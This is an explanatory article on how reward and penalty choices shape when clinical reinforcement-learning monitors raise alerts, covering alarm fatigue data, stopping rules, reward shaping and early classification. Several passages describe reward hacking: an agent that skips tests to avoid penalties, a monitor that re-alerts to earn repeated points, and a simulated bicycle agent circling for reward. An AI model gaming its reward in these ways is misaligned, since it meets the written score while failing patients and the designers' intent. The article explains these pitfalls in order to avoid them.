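# Reward design for cautious clinical reinforcement-learning agents: false alarms against late alerts

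## False alarms, late alerts and reward functions: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards and penalties to learn which action to take in each situation. In medicine, researchers have mostly applied it to treatment, such as dosing drugs or weaning patients from a ventilator. Some have applied it to deciding when software should warn a nurse, doctor or patient that something is about to go wrong. Such software can give a false alarm, warn too early to be useful, warn too late, or fail to warn at all. The designers have to assign a number to each of these failures before the program can learn, and those numbers largely determine how often it sounds an alert.

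### A monitor that chooses every hour

A bedside monitor on a general ward might choose every hour whether to wait or alert. The program that makes this choice is the agent. At each time step, it observes the patient's state and chooses an action. The state is the information the agent receives about the patient at that hour. In *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) list its usual components as demographics, vital signs, laboratory tests and other biomarkers. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The reward function assigns numbers to the agent's actions and their results.

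Suppose the designers of this monitor choose four rewards. The monitor earns 0 points for an hour of waiting with nothing wrong and loses 1 for an alert that no event follows. It earns 10 for an alert between one and six hours before the patient's blood pressure collapses, and loses 20 for a collapse without such an alert. These figures are invented, but designers of a real system have to invent theirs too, because the mathematics doesn't supply them.

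The agent learns to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole stay, not the reward of the next hour. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write this sum as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each time step it lies in the future. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more than it may seem. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, the 20-point penalty for a collapse twelve hours away weighs 17.7 points now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it weighs 5.6, and the agent has much less reason to warn half a day ahead. Two teams could copy the same four penalties and end up with monitors of quite different temper.

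To choose between actions, many agents estimate an action value, $Q(s,a)$: the return they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following their policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. So the value of waiting at 3 a.m. is this hour's reward plus the discounted value of the better choice at 4 a.m., when another set of readings has come in. The equation assumes that the present state holds everything relevant about the past, and Riachi and colleagues note that designers can arrange this by folding the history into the state. If the monitor's state leaves out how many alerts the nurse has already had that night, the agent cannot learn to hold back the ninth.

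### Four errors of timing

Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 14:00 on a Thursday. An alert at 10:00 that day is a good one. An alert on Tuesday afternoon is premature. The collapse does follow, but the nurse who comes to the bed on Tuesday finds nothing to treat. An alert at 13:50 is late because it leaves too little time to act. If the monitor never alerts, the collapse is a missed event. An alert for the patient in the next bed, who goes home well on Friday, is a false alarm. The time between an alert and the event it warns of is the lead time.

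Evaluations can easily fail to distinguish these errors. If any alert before the event counts as a success, Tuesday's alert and the one at 13:50 both qualify. A strict six-hour window would make Tuesday's alert a false alarm, so the same monitor can look better or worse depending on the evaluation.

False alarms and late alerts harm different people. A false alarm first affects the nurse, who has to stop a task and walk to the bed, and the patient may lose sleep, worry or have a needless blood test. A premature alert has the same immediate effects and perhaps does more harm later, since a nurse who found nothing on Tuesday has some reason to doubt an alert on Thursday. Late alerts and missed events mainly harm the patient. Later patients also suffer when staff ignore their alerts because earlier ones came to nothing. A reward function that adds up points patient by patient omits this harm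 unless its designers raise the false-alarm penalty to account for it.

### What alarms do to the people who hear them

Researchers have counted the alarms from ordinary hospital monitors, which go off when a vital sign crosses a set limit. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) recorded 600,452 monitor alarms over 31 days in October 2019 in a 27-bed Australian intensive care unit. Each occupied bed had about 41 alarms per hour, or close to 980 per day, and staff acted on 5% of them. Alarms were less frequent at three Swedish emergency departments in late 2023. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 11 to 15 clinical alarms per monitor per day there, plus 34 to 89 technical ones, which signal problems such as a loose electrode.

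How many of these alarms are false depends on the definition of "false". *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* uses the word only for measurement errors and calls an alarm non-actionable when the measurement is right but staff need do nothing. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, treat the two terms as synonyms. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 sessions in a children's hospital. Instead of calling alarms true or false, they recorded whether the monitor had read the patient correctly (a valid alarm) and whether anyone needed to act (an actionable one). In intensive care, 76% of the clinical alarms were valid and 13% were actionable, compared with 39% and 1% on the general ward. Heart-rate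 alarms in intensive care were 95% valid and 1% actionable, so better sensors would have prevented few of them. For an agent that warns of events, actionability is the measure that matters, because a correct reading that leads to nothing is still a false alarm.

In the same films, nurses outside the room took longer to answer a potentially critical alarm when the patient had produced more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the median changed little (9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes), but the time by which nurses had answered 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes to 64. This is an association among 36 nurses, too few for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload, and nurses whose patients had more alarms may also have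 been busier.

Johansson and colleagues found a more selective slowdown. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. On the fitted trend, a hundred extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response time for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to alarms that sound serious and to delay the others. That is probably a problem for early warnings, which are designed for patients who do not look very ill yet.

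Hospital staff don't respond to every alarm. Ron and colleagues observed two Israeli intensive care units, leaving out alarms they judged irrelevant and counting even a glance at the monitor as a reaction. Staff in the adult unit still reacted to only half of the alarms, both before and after the hospital let nurses set the alarm limits themselves. In the children's unit, the share went from 65% to 69%. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of 13 studies, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. They also describe deaths after staff had switched alarms off. Newer equipment has similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors found mostly negative effects.

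The cause of the fatigue is less clear. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied on-screen reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and less likely still when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance did not decline over the months after a new reminder went live. Clinicians sometimes override an alert for good reasons, so a low acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But if volume and repetition cause fatigue, the tenth false alarm of a shift does more harm than the first, and the flat 1-point penalty in the invented monitor does not account for that.

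### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

A monitor can be fairly accurate and still produce far more false alarms than true alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients will have an event, and the monitor has 80% sensitivity (it alerts for 80% of the patients who will have an event) and 90% specificity (it does not alert for 90% of those who will not). It will produce 8 true alarms and 99 false ones.

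| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of 107 alerts, 8 are real. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that a real event follows, is therefore 7.5%, and the nurse answers about twelve false alarms for every true one. Most alerts are false because a tenth of the 990 cases without an event trigger one, which produces 99 false alarms, while only 10 cases have an event to detect. Perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only to 9% (10 real alerts out of 109). Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would bring it to about 45%.

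Given these counts, an agent rewarded simply for being right would learn never to alert. With 1 point for each correct verdict and minus 1 for each wrong one, this monitor scores 899 minus 101, or 798, while a monitor that never alerts scores 980. The penalty for a missed event therefore has to be larger than the penalty for a false alarm, and the central design choice is how much larger.

Ten events per 1,000 patients is realistic. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, report about 11 cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care per 1,000 admissions at a South Korean hospital. If anything the table flatters an hourly monitor, because it allows one verdict per patient. An hourly monitor has 24 chances a day to be wrong. If each hour carried an independent 1% chance of a false alarm,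 21% of the patients with nothing wrong would set one off within a day. (One hour's readings resemble the last hour's, so the real figure would be lower.)

### Two opposite meanings of "cautious"

People call a clinical agent cautious in two conflicting senses. They may mean that it waits until it is sure before alerting, because its designers want to avoid false alarms, or that it alerts even when it is unsure, because they want to avoid missing an event.

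Waiting can be very cheap. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that held each alarm back for half a minute would have spared the staff most of them, at the price of half a minute's delay for the rest. With slower illnesses the price goes up. Jang and colleagues, several of whom work for the company AITRICS, studied a score from 0 to 100 that estimates a ward patient's risk of deteriorating within six hours. They compared several cut-offs above which the score would trigger an alarm:

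| Cut-off | How they chose it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 78% | 84% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| 29 | Tolerable number of alarms | 59% | 95% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| 60 | Best F1 score (a balance of sensitivity and positive predictive value) | 19% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

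The model is the same in all three rows, and the percentages refer to individual readings, not patients. At a setting of 60, the score rarely alerts anyone, but it flags fewer than a fifth of the readings that precede an event and gives nearly two hours less warning than at 15. A hospital could call either setting cautious, so the word is unclear unless the designers state which error they meant to avoid. It is equally ambiguous for agents that give drugs, because withholding a dose can be careful or dangerous.

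The middle row also shows that caution can come from a constraint instead of a reward. Jang and colleagues first fixed a range of 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days and then looked for a cut-off that kept the alarm rate within it. The system must respect this limit, even if exceeding it would catch more events.

### Thresholds and sequential learners

Like most hospital alert systems, that Korean score is a supervised risk model with a threshold, not a reinforcement-learning agent. A supervised model learns from past patients whose outcomes are on record and estimates the current patient's risk. People decide how high that risk must be before an alarm sounds. Perera and colleagues are enthusiastic about reinforcement learning, but they credit supervised learning with the main advances in early warning so far.

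A threshold treats each hour separately. It compares the risk at 3 a.m. with a fixed number, even if a blood result is due at 4. A sequential learner can, in principle, put a value on that result and wait for it when waiting would do little harm. If its state and training data contain the relevant information, it can also learn that a second alert ten minutes after the first adds little, or that an alert at shift change tends to go unanswered. Riachi and colleagues make the general point that an action's effect depends on the actions that come after it, so a model that predicts outcomes does not directly find the best sequence of actions.

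How much reinforcement learning helps with alerts is uncertain. A drug changes the patient's condition, which the choice of the next dose must take into account, but an alert has no effect unless someone responds. If the training data contain no responses to alerts, the agent only has to learn when to alert, and a good risk model with a hand-written rule against repeated alerts may do nearly as well.

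The training data are also a difficulty. Hospitals can rarely let an agent experiment on patients, so most clinical work uses offline learning, in which the agent learns a policy from past records. Riachi and colleagues describe the standard hazard, which is that the agent can overestimate the value of actions that the records do not contain. One remedy is pessimism, which means giving low estimated value to actions that are rare in the records. This makes the agent cautious in another way, by keeping it close to what clinicians already did, regardless of the reward function.

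Good test results can also mislead if there is label leakage, which means giving a model information in training or testing that it could not have in use. For example, a monitor that learned to predict cardiac arrest from records that include the call to the resuscitation team would do very well in tests. It would be useless at the bedside, where it would have to predict the arrest before anyone made that call.

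Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while failing to do what the designers wanted. Riachi and colleagues imagine an agent that also decides which tests to order, and that stops suggesting blood tests because it can't lose points for a worsening infection it doesn't detect. The invented monitor has a similar flaw. Its designers give it 10 points for every alert in the useful window, so six hourly alerts for a single collapse earn 60 points, and the nurse gets five repeats of a warning she has already answered.

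## How the size of each penalty decides when an agent alerts

### One decision

Suppose the monitor gets a single chance. It has to alert now or stay silent for good, and the patient will collapse with probability $p$. Write $F$ for the cost of a false alarm, $B$ for the benefit of a hit (an alert in good time before a real event) and $M$ for the cost of a miss. On average an alert earns $pB-(1-p)F$, and silence earns $-pM$. The alert is the better choice when

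$$pB-(1-p)F > -pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+B+M}$$

With $F=1$, $B=5$ and $M=14$, the agent should alert when a patient's risk is above 1/20, or 5%. Raising $F$ to 2 raises the threshold to 2/21, about 9.5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 9.5% then no longer set off an alarm, even though their readings haven't changed.

Only the proportions matter: multiply all three numbers by ten and the threshold is still 5%. $B$ and $M$ also enter only as a sum, so a team that pays 19 points for a hit and nothing for a miss gets the same monitor as a team that pays nothing for a hit and deducts 19 for a miss. (With hourly alerts the two differ, because only the reward for hits invites repeats.)

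By the same formula, a hospital that sets its cut-off at $p^*$ behaves as if $(B+M)/F$ were $(1-p^*)/p^*$. With a 5% cut-off, it treats one caught event as worth 19 false alarms, and with a 1% cut-off, 99. Asking the nurses whether they agree with that number is probably a better check on the cut-off than most accuracy scores.

All of this assumes that $p$ is accurate. Suppose a model reports twice the true risk, so that only 5% of the patients it scores at 10% collapse. An agent set to alert at 5% will then alert at a true risk of 2.5%, and nurses will get more alarms than the designers intended.

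### Three hours, solved backwards

An hourly monitor that waits can still alert an hour later, with one more reading to go on. Deciding whether it should is an optimal-stopping problem, the mathematical name for choosing when to stop watching and act. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a collapse given the readings up to hour $t$, and suppose that the first alert ends the episode. The Bellman equation then has two branches:

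$$V_t(p_t)=\max\Big\{\,p_tB_t-(1-p_t)F,\;\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(p_{t+1})\big]\Big\}$$

The left branch is the value of alerting now, and the right branch is the value of waiting, averaged over the possible next readings. In the last hour, the value of waiting is $-\gamma p_tM$, the expected penalty for a miss. $B$ now has a time index because a warning is worth less as the time to act on it runs out. The scoring rule of the sepsis challenge, covered in a later section, also varies with the hour.

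A small case, with 1,000 patients of whom 100 will collapse at hour 4, can be solved by hand. The monitor can alert at hour 1, 2 or 3, and a hit is worth 5, 4 or 3 points respectively. As before, $F=1$ and $M=14$, and for now $\gamma=1$. A new reading arrives before hour 2 and another before hour 3. Each is bad for 80% of the patients who will collapse and 20% of the others. The calculation starts at hour 3, the last chance to alert, and works back. The table shows total points for each group.

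| Hour | Readings so far | Patients | Will collapse | Alert | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two bad | 100 | 64 | 156 | −896 | Alert |
| 3 | One bad, one good (each order) | 160 | 16 | −96 | −224 | Alert |
| 3 | Two good | 580 | 4 | −564 | −56 | Wait |
| 2 | Bad | 260 | 80 | 140 | 60 | Alert |
| 2 | Good | 740 | 20 | −640 | −152 | Wait |
| 1 | None yet | 1,000 | 100 | −400 | −12 | Wait |

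Alerting for all 260 patients with a bad reading at hour 2 earns 80 × 4 for the hits and loses 180 for the false alarms, which leaves 140. Waiting splits them into 100 patients with a second bad reading and 160 with a good one. The best results for those groups, from the hour-3 rows, are 156 and −96, so waiting is worth 60.

At hour 1 every patient has a 10% risk, twice the 5% threshold for a single decision. The best policy still waits, because an hour's delay loses one point per hit, while the next reading clears 720 of the 900 patients who would have been false alarms. A monitor that applied the 5% threshold every hour would alert for all 1,000 patients at hour 1.

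### Quickest detection

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a close relative of this problem. A stream of readings follows one probability distribution until an unknown moment $\nu$, say the hour when an infection takes hold, and a different one afterwards. The detector chooses an alarm time $\tau$. Shiryaev's objective, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out in a review of the field, adds the probability of a false alarm to the expected delay:

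$$\min_\tau\; P(\tau<\nu)+c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau-\nu)^+\big]$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for one hour's delay relative to the penalty for one false alarm, and the small plus sign means that an early alarm counts as zero delay. Shiryaev assumed that a change that hasn't happened yet has the same chance $\rho$ of happening each hour. Under that assumption, the best rule is to track $p_n$, the posterior probability that the change has already happened given the first $n$ readings, and sound the alarm when $p_n$ first reaches a fixed threshold.

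Updating $p_n$ takes two steps. The detector first allows for a change in the past hour, which gives $\tilde p=p_{n-1}+(1-p_{n-1})\rho$. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading:

$$p_n=\frac{\tilde p\,L_n}{\tilde p\,L_n+(1-\tilde p)}$$

$L_n$ is how many times more likely the reading is after the change than before it. If $\rho=1\%$ and each reading is four times more likely after the change, $p_n$ rises from 0 to 4%, 17%, 46%, 78% and then 93%. The agent alerts at the third reading if the threshold is 40% and at the fifth if it is 90%.

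How high should the threshold be? Compare alerting now with waiting exactly one more hour. The extra hour costs $c$ if the change has already happened, or $cp$ on average. It saves a false alarm if the change arrives within that hour, which has probability $(1-p)\rho$. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at least as long as

$$p<\frac{\rho}{\rho+c}$$

The best threshold is never lower than this, and it can be higher because waiting longer than an hour may also be worthwhile. The expression has the same form as $F/(F+B+M)$. With $\rho=0.01$, this lower bound is 91% for a delay penalty of 0.001 and 9% for a penalty of 0.1.

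A designer can also set a limit, $\alpha$, on the probability of a false alarm and minimize the average delay within that limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) states that the best rule is a posterior threshold that makes the false-alarm probability exactly $\alpha$. Setting the threshold at $1-\alpha$ is a safe approximation, since an alarm at 90% certainty is wrong at most 10% of the time. *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2020) proves that if the best rule for some penalty $c$ has a false-alarm probability of exactly $\alpha$, it is also the best rule under the limit $\alpha$. The paper also notes that when $\alpha$ is at least $1-\rho$, the best rule is to sound the alarm at once.

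Shiryaev's threshold stays the same from hour to hour because, with a constant $\rho$, the future looks the same at every hour. The three-hour patients have a deadline, so their thresholds vary. His objective also gives an early alarm the same one-point penalty whether it comes an hour or a week before the change, so it does not distinguish a premature alert from a false one. The exact result also requires independent readings, and vital signs are not independent. For dependent readings, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) offers rules that come close to optimal as the permitted false-alarm probability approaches zero, but this is of little help on a ward where most alarms are false.

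### Discounting and paying an agent to wait

To see how far discounting moves a threshold, return to the single decision and let the event lie $k$ hours ahead. Suppose the agent pays for a false alarm immediately but receives $B$ or pays $M$ only when the event comes. The threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{F}{F+\gamma^k(B+M)}$$

For an event twelve hours away, a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ raises the alert threshold from 5% to 5.6%. With $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is 15.7%, about three times what the penalties alone imply. If the designers delay the false-alarm penalty until hour twelve as well, when it is clear that no event occurred, discounting shrinks both penalties equally and the threshold returns to 5%.

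Over several hours, discounting makes an agent seek gains sooner and postpone losses. The three-hour example shows the second effect once the false-alarm penalty is 2 points. Alerting at hour 2 for the 260 patients with a bad reading now totals −40. Without discounting, waiting would be worse, at −104. With $\gamma=0.75$ per hour (a steep rate, chosen to show the effect within three hours), waiting is worth −36 because the resulting misses are two hours away, so the agent waits.

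| Setting | Hits at hour 2 | Hits at hour 3 | Missed events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F=1$, $\gamma=1$ | 80 | 16 | 4 | 324 |
| $F=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 80 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| $F=2$, $\gamma=0.75$ | 0 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| $F=1$, $\gamma=1$, bonus of 1/3 point per hour of waiting | 0 | 96 | 4 | 324 |

The last row adds a small reward for every hour the agent waits, a method also used for the gait agent in the next section. By waiting from hour 2 to hour 3, the agent gains 87 points across the 260 patients and loses only 80 points of benefit from the later alert. It therefore alerts for the same patients an hour later, which avoids no false alarms and gives 80 people less warning.

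### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards like this to help an agent learn, because the rewards they care about are rare. Klassen (2016) quotes researchers' account of the classic failure in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

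Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Every policy that was best before is still best, and no other policy becomes best. The proof takes a few lines. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*(s,a)$ and rearrange. The result is the Bellman equation for the new rewards, with the solution

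$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The value of every action in state $s$ has dropped by the same amount, so if alerting beat waiting by 0.3 before, it still does. The same identity holds for any policy, as Klassen points out, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The theorem needs a condition where episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over an episode of $N$ steps. Nearly all of them cancel, and what remains is

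$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return, $s_0$ the first state and $s_N$ the last. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$. It can influence where and when the episode ends, so $\Phi(s_N)$ has to be zero. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent chooses between one final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any discount factor above 10/99 it picks the worthless one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the condition intuitively: the agent hands back each potential at its next move, and after the last state there is no next move.

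This matters for alerting because an alert often ends the episode. Suppose the designers turn the waiting bonus into a proper potential, worth a third of a point for each hour waited and zero once the episode ends. The agent still gains a third of a point for waiting from hour 1 to hour 2, but it loses that third when it alerts at hour 2, so the bonus no longer delays the alert to hour 3. If the designers forget to set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps the bonus and the delay returns. Adding the same constant to every step's reward has a similar effect, since the agent receives the constant more times in a longer episode.

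Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without this form, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment, unless the designers know more about that environment. The guarantee holds for a fixed $\Phi$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise the added reward during training, which need their own conditions.

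Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives none but starts with different estimates of $Q$. The potential therefore acts only as an initial guess, which experience later overwrites.

A potential that favours waiting can steer an agent away from reckless alerts while it is learning. This does not make the final policy worse, but it cannot make it more cautious either. If the best policy under the current rewards raises too many alarms, the designers have to change the objective.

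### Early classification of time series

Researchers outside medicine have tested such choices of reward on a larger scale. In early classification of time series, a program receives measurements one at a time and must name the class of the whole series as early as it sensibly can. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, define the cost of deciding at time $t$ as

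$$C_m(\hat y\mid y)+C_d(t)$$

The first term is the penalty for predicting class $\hat y$ when the true class is $y$, and the second is the penalty for delay. In many systems, a classifier estimates the class at every step, and a separate trigger function determines when to release the estimate. Studies usually set the penalty for any wrong class to 1 and make the delay penalty increase linearly. Renault and colleagues object that in many applications missing a critical state is far worse than raising a needless alarm, and that the harm from delay can grow at an increasing rate.

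Delay may also be worse for some patients than for others. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of internal bleeding and gastroenteritis, whose early symptoms can look alike in an emergency department. An hour's delay is much worse for the patient who is bleeding. The paper also notes that the standard problem is narrower than real monitoring because it has a known deadline and allows only one decision per series, which can't be changed. A ward monitor can alert again, and it never has to report that a patient is well.

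In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to act as the trigger function. They used 30 datasets from two public archives and divided each series into 20 steps. At each step the agent received a few features, such as the classifier's confidence and the time elapsed, and chose to wait or to trigger. In the main experiments, the penalty for missing the rarer class was 100 times the penalty for the opposite error. The delay penalty rose exponentially, to 10 times its starting value halfway through and 100 times at the deadline. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 set the balance, with higher values increasing the penalty for errors and reducing the penalty for delay.

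They then held the inputs constant and compared five versions of the reward:

| Reward | Charge for delay | Charge when the agent triggers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | At every step | Cost of a wrong class |
| R1-END | All at the end | Cost of a wrong class |
| R2 | At every step, but only after the best moment in hindsight | Difference from the error cost at that moment |
| R2-END | As R2, but all at the end | As R2 |
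| R3 | None | Number of steps from the best moment |

R3 did badly at every value of $\alpha$. None of the other four stood out, although R1 was perhaps slightly better at intermediate values. In particular, it made no difference whether the reward penalized delay at each step or all at once.

That tie follows from the theorem of Ng and colleagues. In these experiments $\gamma$ was 1, so the hourly penalties add up to the final sum. R1 is R1-END plus a shaping term whose potential is minus the total delay penalty so far, and which falls to zero when the episode ends. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy, and could differ only in how easily an agent learns it. With 20 steps, the hourly penalties evidently didn't help learning much. The result might differ with longer episodes, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the two rewards no longer match.

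R3's failure is more instructive for alarm design. R3 was based on the agent's distance from the ideal moment and did not reflect how serious a mistake would be. Yet the best agents in the study often triggered some way from that moment and had lower total penalties. The ideal moment is the point with the lowest penalty, identified after the series has finished. An agent halfway through doesn't know which series it is in, and waiting a few more steps to find out may be worth the delay.

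When Renault and colleagues lowered the discount factor, the agent tended to postpone its decisions, which hurt its results when delay was heavily penalized. When delay carried no penalty ($\alpha=1$), a discount factor of 0.8 did better than the original 1, which they suggest may be because discounting reduces overfitting. The postponement fits the arithmetic above, since under these rewards a trigger can only bring a penalty, and discounting makes later penalties smaller.

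The study also bears on whether alerting needs reinforcement learning. The full agent had the best average rank of the methods tested, with its clearest lead where the delay penalty was small. It generally decided later than the other methods, but it made fewer heavily penalized errors, which more than offset the delay. But when the agent saw only a coarse confidence level, a hand-designed rule with the same input beat it on almost 85% of the datasets at $\alpha=0.8$. With equal error penalties and a linear delay penalty, no method was significantly better than another. A supervised method that received the agent's richer inputs came closer to the full agent and was significantly worse only for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Renault and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Good inputs and realistic penalties seem to account for much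 of the improvement.

### Four sources of caution

A clinical agent may hold back from alerting because of a penalty, a constraint, a risk measure or pessimism. These can look identical on a chart of alerts per day, but they respond differently when conditions change.

With a penalty, the designers set a price and accept whatever number of alarms results. A constraint works the other way round, as in the Korean hospital that first fixed a tolerable alarm rate. The usual method turns the limit back into a price. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ its expected number of false alarms and $d$ the limit, the algorithm solves

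$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is an extra penalty per false alarm. The algorithm raises it while the policy exceeds the false-alarm limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. In the three-hour example with $F=1$, the best policy gives 324 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Suppose the ward will accept 200. The multiplier settles at about 0.89, which makes the effective penalty for a false alarm about 1.89. With that penalty, alerting and staying silent are equally good for a patient with a 10% risk at hour 3. To give exactly 200 false alarms, the policy has to alert for about one in seven of these patients at random, which a hospital might find hard to defend. If more borderline patients arrive next winter, false alarms will increase under a fixed penalty, while a constraint will limit them but miss more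 events.

A risk measure changes what the agent maximises. Conditional value at risk at the 5% level is the average result over the worst 5% of cases, here 50 patients out of 1,000. Under the policy with the best overall average, those 50 are 4 misses and 46 false alarms, and they average −2.04 points. If the monitor alerts for everybody at hour 1, there are no misses and each of the worst 50 scores −1. An agent that maximises this measure will therefore alert for all 1,000 patients at hour 1, and 900 of those alarms will be false. Risk aversion can make an agent alert more often because the worst cases are usually misses.

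Pessimism comes from the learning algorithm. A simple version subtracts $k/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of an action, where $n$ is the number of times the records show that action in a similar state. At hour 2, after a bad reading, alerting is worth 0.54 points per patient and waiting is worth 0.23. If $k=1$ and the records contain 400 cases of waiting and 4 of alerting, the estimates drop to 0.18 for waiting and 0.04 for alerting, so the agent waits. With 100 recorded alerts, the estimate for alerting would be 0.44 and the agent would alert. If the clinicians in the records had nearly always called for help, the same rule would have pushed the agent towards alerting.

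Renault and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the 2025 experiments by simulating both waiting and triggering at every step of every training series, so neither action was rare. This worked because a trigger does not alter the recorded series. Nobody can fill in the records of a drug trial that way, because a dose that was not given would have changed the patient.

A practical test of whether caution is a goal or a side effect is to ask if it survives more data or another algorithm.

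| Source | With much more data | With another algorithm and the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Stays | Stays |
| Constraint | Stays | Stays if the algorithm enforces the limit |
| Conditional value at risk | Stays | Disappears if the algorithm maximises the average |
| Pessimism | Fades as the records come to cover both actions | May disappear |

If clinicians at a hospital never tried an action, even a million more records from that hospital will not reduce the agent's pessimism about it. But more data can reveal when an agent's caution comes from having too few examples. An agent trained on three collapses may stay silent only because it has not learned to recognize one, and that silence should end once it has trained on three hundred.

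Caution can pass the test without anyone having intended it. A discount factor of 0.9 is part of the objective, so the reluctance it causes will remain with any amount of data and any competent algorithm, even if the designers chose that value only because it made training more stable.

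## Warning of freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease can find in mid-stride that their feet will no longer move, which clinicians call freezing of gait. In *Freezing of Gait Prediction using Proactive Agent that Learns from Selected Experience*, Sukmana, Bae and Shibata (2026) describe an agent that tries to warn of a freeze several seconds ahead, and they say its reward makes it cautious. They publish the reward values, so readers can work out whether those values would make an agent wait.

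### Freezing, and the cues that help

Freezes tend to happen when a patient starts walking, turns or goes through a narrow space such as a doorway. In *What is new in Freezing of Gait?*, Gülke and Lewis (2026) report that about 80% of patients across all stages of the disease have them. These patients fall more often and break more bones than those who don't freeze. Drugs and surgery only partly relieve freezing, so many patients also use cues, such as the beat of a metronome, stripes on the floor or a vibration against the leg. A cue draws the patient's attention to walking, which then depends less on habit and more on deliberate control.

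Patients who have to switch a cue on by hand often do so too late. A cue that runs all day is a burden, and Gülke and Lewis add that patients can get used to repeated cues, which then help less. Several groups have therefore built devices that give a cue only when needed. In *On-Demand Cueing for Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease*, Zoetewei, Herman and colleagues (2024) tested one such device in a randomised trial with 63 people who froze every day. The device played sounds when it detected a freeze. Patients froze considerably less while they wore it (an effect size of 0.57), but after four weeks of use, they did no better than the control group when they were not wearing it.

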